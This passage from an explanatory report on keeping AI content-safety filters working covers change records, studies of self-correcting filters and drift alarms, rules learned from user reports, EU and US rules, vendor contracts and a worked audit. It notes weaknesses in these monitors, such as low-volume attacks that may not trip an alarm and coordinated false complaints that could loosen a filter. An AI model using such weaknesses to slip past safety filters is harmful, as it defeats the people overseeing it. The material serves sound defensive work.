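Each entry should give the old and new settings, who made the change, why, the expected effect on misses and false alarms, and a date for review. "Pest-control customers kept triggering the poison rule; review on June 1" is much more useful than "Too many alerts" because someone can later check whether the reason still applies.

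At ten minutes an entry, recording 40 changes a year would cost the shop about $400. The Boston hospital had a policy of recording changes, but someone still changed the lead reminder without recording it. So the owner should also compare the live settings with the last entry for each one every month, to find any changes that somebody forgot to record.

### Filters that correct their own verdicts

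Automation can take over some of the upkeep. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds two small detectors to an existing filter. They read the filter's internal activity and estimate the chance that its verdict conflicts with the deployer's policy. One checks passed exchanges for misses, and the other checks blocked exchanges for false alarms. The system reverses a verdict when the estimated chance of a conflict exceeds 50%. Staff train the detectors on labeled examples without changing the filter.

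Agreement with the policy, as judged by a language model, rose in all six combinations of three filters and two datasets. The system caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful exchanges that the filters had missed. In the combination where it caught 81%, however, the false alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, which would block 70,000 more harmless requests a day at a service that receives a million of them. False alarms fell in three of the other five combinations. Harm is usually much rarer in live traffic than in these datasets, so a deployer would have to calibrate the detectors on its own traffic before letting them reverse any of the filters' decisions.

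The same detectors also monitor for drift. Sandoval and Topcu added a new category of harmful material to recorded traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically after about 420 exchanges from the new category had arrived and it had reached 11.5% of traffic. The experiment doesn't show whether an attack that stayed at 1% of traffic would ever set off the alarm. There were also 14 false alarms in 90 runs with no attack. A simpler monitor that tracked only the filter's scores caught all 100 attacks slightly later, with no false alarms in the runs without an attack.

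The method's main advantage is that it can repair itself after an alarm. The system requested 300 new labels at a time, refitted its detectors and checked the result on 300 more. In 79 of 100 cases, it brought the catch rate and false alarm rate to within five percentage points of their earlier levels in four attempts or fewer. The median case needed 600 labels, or ten hours of work for someone who labels one a minute.

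Calling these updates "repairs" may overstate their effect. In 35 of the 79 cases, the update didn't raise the catch rate, and the median gain was 1.4 points. Many of these systems had probably stayed close to the standard without an update. Repeated repairs also seemed to make the alarm less sensitive, because the system came to treat earlier attacks as normal traffic. In two of five sequences of campaigns, a later campaign set off no alarm.

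Sandoval and Topcu simulated the drift and ran the full repair cycle on only one filter and one dataset. The method also needs access to the filter's internal activity, which customers of hosted filters usually don't have.

### Rules written from users' reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model decides whether to allow each request. At the end of each day, a larger model turns reported mistakes into general written rules, which the small model can then consult. Where similar cases had different correct answers, the system adds narrower rules to tell them apart.

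A general rule comes into use only when enough reports support it. If s reports support a rule and none contradict it, the system calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy:

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule must score at least 0.55, which takes five supporting reports. One report gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. The five reports need not concern the rule's subject, because the system initially counts all of a day's reports with the same correct answer as support for each new rule. If six of a day's reported mistakes should have been refusals, a new rule about sharing medical records could start with six supporting reports even if only one of them concerned medical records.

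LiSA raised the average score on three collections of privacy and misuse cases from 0.818 to 0.962, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. The best competing method reached 0.936. When a random 20% of the reports were wrong, LiSA still scored 0.917, compared with 0.854 when it used general rules without waiting for enough support.

These simulations lasted five to ten days, with 50 or 60 requests a day, and the system received a report of every mistake it made. A real filter's users would report far fewer misses, because attackers who get through won't complain. Customers whose harmless questions get blocked may, so real reports would tend to loosen the filter. Attackers could also send in false complaints, and five matching ones might be enough to create a rule in their favor. Kim and colleagues tested random errors, not a coordinated campaign, so the shop should have someone approve every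 rule that loosens the filter.

### Filters that read a written policy

Some classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, take the deployer's written policy as input each time they classify a message. If a shop decides its chatbot must stop giving dosage advice, an employee can add a sentence to the policy instead of collecting examples and retraining a filter.

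This makes a policy change much easier, but the shop still has to retest, because the model may apply the new sentence too broadly or too narrowly. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that its own models take more time and computing power. A deployer could use a fast filter for most traffic and send only doubtful messages to the slower model.

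Sandoval and Topcu's results suggest how much worse a filter can perform on a rule it wasn't trained on. They added a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. On one dataset, the detection rate of two filters not trained on this rule was about 12 percentage points lower for violations of it than for violations of familiar rules. The extra detectors reduced the gap to under two points.

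Automation reduces the work of labeling, retraining and writing rules. People still have to find the voice channel that nobody connected and decide what the shop's policy should be. Automation also adds a system that needs an owner, because an automatic repair can go wrong unnoticed, just as the filter can.

### What European law requires

A deployer can drop its own procedure more easily than one that the law enforces. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for upkeep, but they mainly cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the current rule requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to have a written plan and to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the law's requirements.

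Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties than providers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, they must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, keep logs for at least six months and report risks to the provider. IAPP notes that many mid-sized companies have retention policies but can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems.

Most of these requirements don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments in July 2026 delayed the main high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* argues that providers of AI in some regulated products have had to monitor performance since August 2026, because the amendments delayed only a different chapter of the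 law. But the delayed chapter contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear what the monitoring duty would cover.

The amendments also reduced the pressure to update old systems. According to the final text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Adjusting a threshold probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but a company might put off a larger redesign of its safeguards to keep the exemption. The EU also dropped its plan for a mandatory monitoring template and will publish a voluntary one by September 2027.

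Since December 2, 2026, the law has gone further than the monitoring rules by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Orrick explains that the ban covers systems designed to make such material and also systems that can foreseeably produce it because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards. An image generator could therefore become illegal if its filter stopped working. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

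Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), in which they recognize the importance of continuously assessing whether their protections work. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signatories also commit to brief evaluations, monitoring and incident tracking after release. They choose their own acceptable level of risk, but must do so in advance. The code covers models, not the products deployers build with them, so it wouldn't apply to the shop's filter.

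Inspections could make it harder for companies to adopt safeguards only for show. The amendments allow the EU's AI Office to enter premises, examine records, question staff and order access to AI systems. These powers cover products that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and AI in very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other companies.

### What American rules require

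The US has no general law on AI upkeep. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year and report serious incidents. The act makes it risky for a developer to publish a plan and ignore it, but it sets no minimum performance for safeguards and no schedule for retesting them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims.

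A manufacturer of medical AI can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model, how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve. It can then make the changes that pass those tests without submitting a new application. This removes a reason to leave an old model alone and requires evidence for each update. But the plan doesn't require any updates, so a manufacturer could still let its model become outdated.

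Bank regulators have given the most practical advice on upkeep, but it isn't enforceable. The Federal Reserve's guidance covers monitoring a model as products, customers and markets change, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and recalibrating it when performance slips. It replaced guidance that had shaped banks' practices since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance.

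The guidance also excludes generative AI, although it covers other AI models. It could therefore apply to the simple classifier that filters a bank chatbot's messages but not to the chatbot. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (April 2026) announced that regulators would ask for information on banks' use of generative AI. The Financial Express reported in June that regulators were questioning banks about AI but not yet telling them what to do.

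| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring by providers | Delayed for most high-risk systems | Continuing evidence and a written plan |
| EU duties of deployers | Delayed | Monitoring and logs, but no set tests |
| EU ban on certain sexual images | In force since December 2 | Safeguards that actually work |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Continuing assessment against the developer's own limits |
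| California's frontier law | In force | Mainly documents and incident reports |
| FDA change plans | Optional for manufacturers | Evidence for each planned update |
| US bank guidance | Not enforceable | Nothing binding |

None of these rules would require the household-goods shop to retest its filter this year. For most deployers, the contract with the vendor matters more.

### Vendor contracts

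Vendors often keep their code, data and methods secret. The Federal Reserve recommends that banks nevertheless monitor whether a vendor's model remains accurate and suitable. The shop can do this only if its contract gives it enough access, so it should ask for:

- notice of every classifier update, with the old version available for another 30 days
- scores for each message, not just verdicts, and logs that it can export
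- permission to attack the filter in tests, which a vendor's terms of use might otherwise forbid
- a deadline for responding to each reported miss

A performance guarantee needs a test that both sides accept. Suppose the vendor of a new filter promises a miss rate of no more than 10%, tested on 200 fresh attacks that the buyer chooses. A filter with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 20 on average, but it could miss more by chance. If the contract treated 29 or more misses as a breach, that filter would fail about 3% of the time, while one with a 20% miss rate would fail about 98% of the time.

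The vendor could meet this promise with a filter that blocks nearly everything, so the contract should limit false alarms too. The shop should also keep its attacks secret until the test. A small customer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still run the test and use the results to decide whether to renew.

### A worked audit

An auditor who spends a day on the shop's vendor-supplied input filter should ask for these records and check a few of them directly.

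| Record | Who should supply it | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Products that use the model, with a marked message traced through each | Shop | A list with no trace |
| Results on recent attacks | Shop | The same score every month on the same 500 messages |
| Threshold changes and reasons | Shop | The live setting differs from the last entry |
| Flags, decisions and rechecked dismissals | Shop | Nobody has rechecked any |
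| Hours spent on upkeep last quarter | Shop | A job title instead of a number |
| Notices of classifier updates | Vendor | The shop has never received one |
| Response to the last reported miss | Both | The vendor has it on a list, with no date |

The shop's list has two products, website chat and email, but the developer's invoices include a third, a voice channel. The auditor sends a marked message through the voice channel and finds no trace of it in the filter's log. The change record shows that an engineer raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 in September because of complaints, without testing the effect.

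The auditor asks the deputy to score 200 recent attacks and 400 recent harmless messages at both thresholds. The filter misses 50 attacks at 0.6 and 70 at 0.7, and it flags 20 harmless messages at 0.6 and 8 at 0.7. The auditor also notes in the report that the deputy needed help finding the test software.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests, 500 of them harmful. It assumes that a fifth of requests arrive by voice and that the filter would be as accurate on them as on the others.

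| Repair | Harmful requests that reach the model | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 152 |
| Restore the old threshold | 200 | 380 |
| Connect the voice channel | 175 | 190 |
| Both | 125 | 475 |

The shop should connect the voice channel first, because this would stop 65 harmful requests and add only 38 false alarms. Restoring the threshold afterwards would stop another 50 and add 285 false alarms. If each flag takes five minutes to review at $40 an hour, reviewing the extra flags would cost about $22 for each additional harmful request stopped. The shop should restore the threshold if the harm from an average miss outweighs both that cost and the annoyance to honest customers.

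Both faults are the shop's responsibility, since only the shop knew about the voice channel and its own engineer moved the threshold. The vendor had also updated its classifier in June without telling the shop. The contract didn't require notice, so the shop should ask for that term when it renews. The auditor gives the owner two weeks to connect the voice channel and asks the deputy to repeat the test alone in January.
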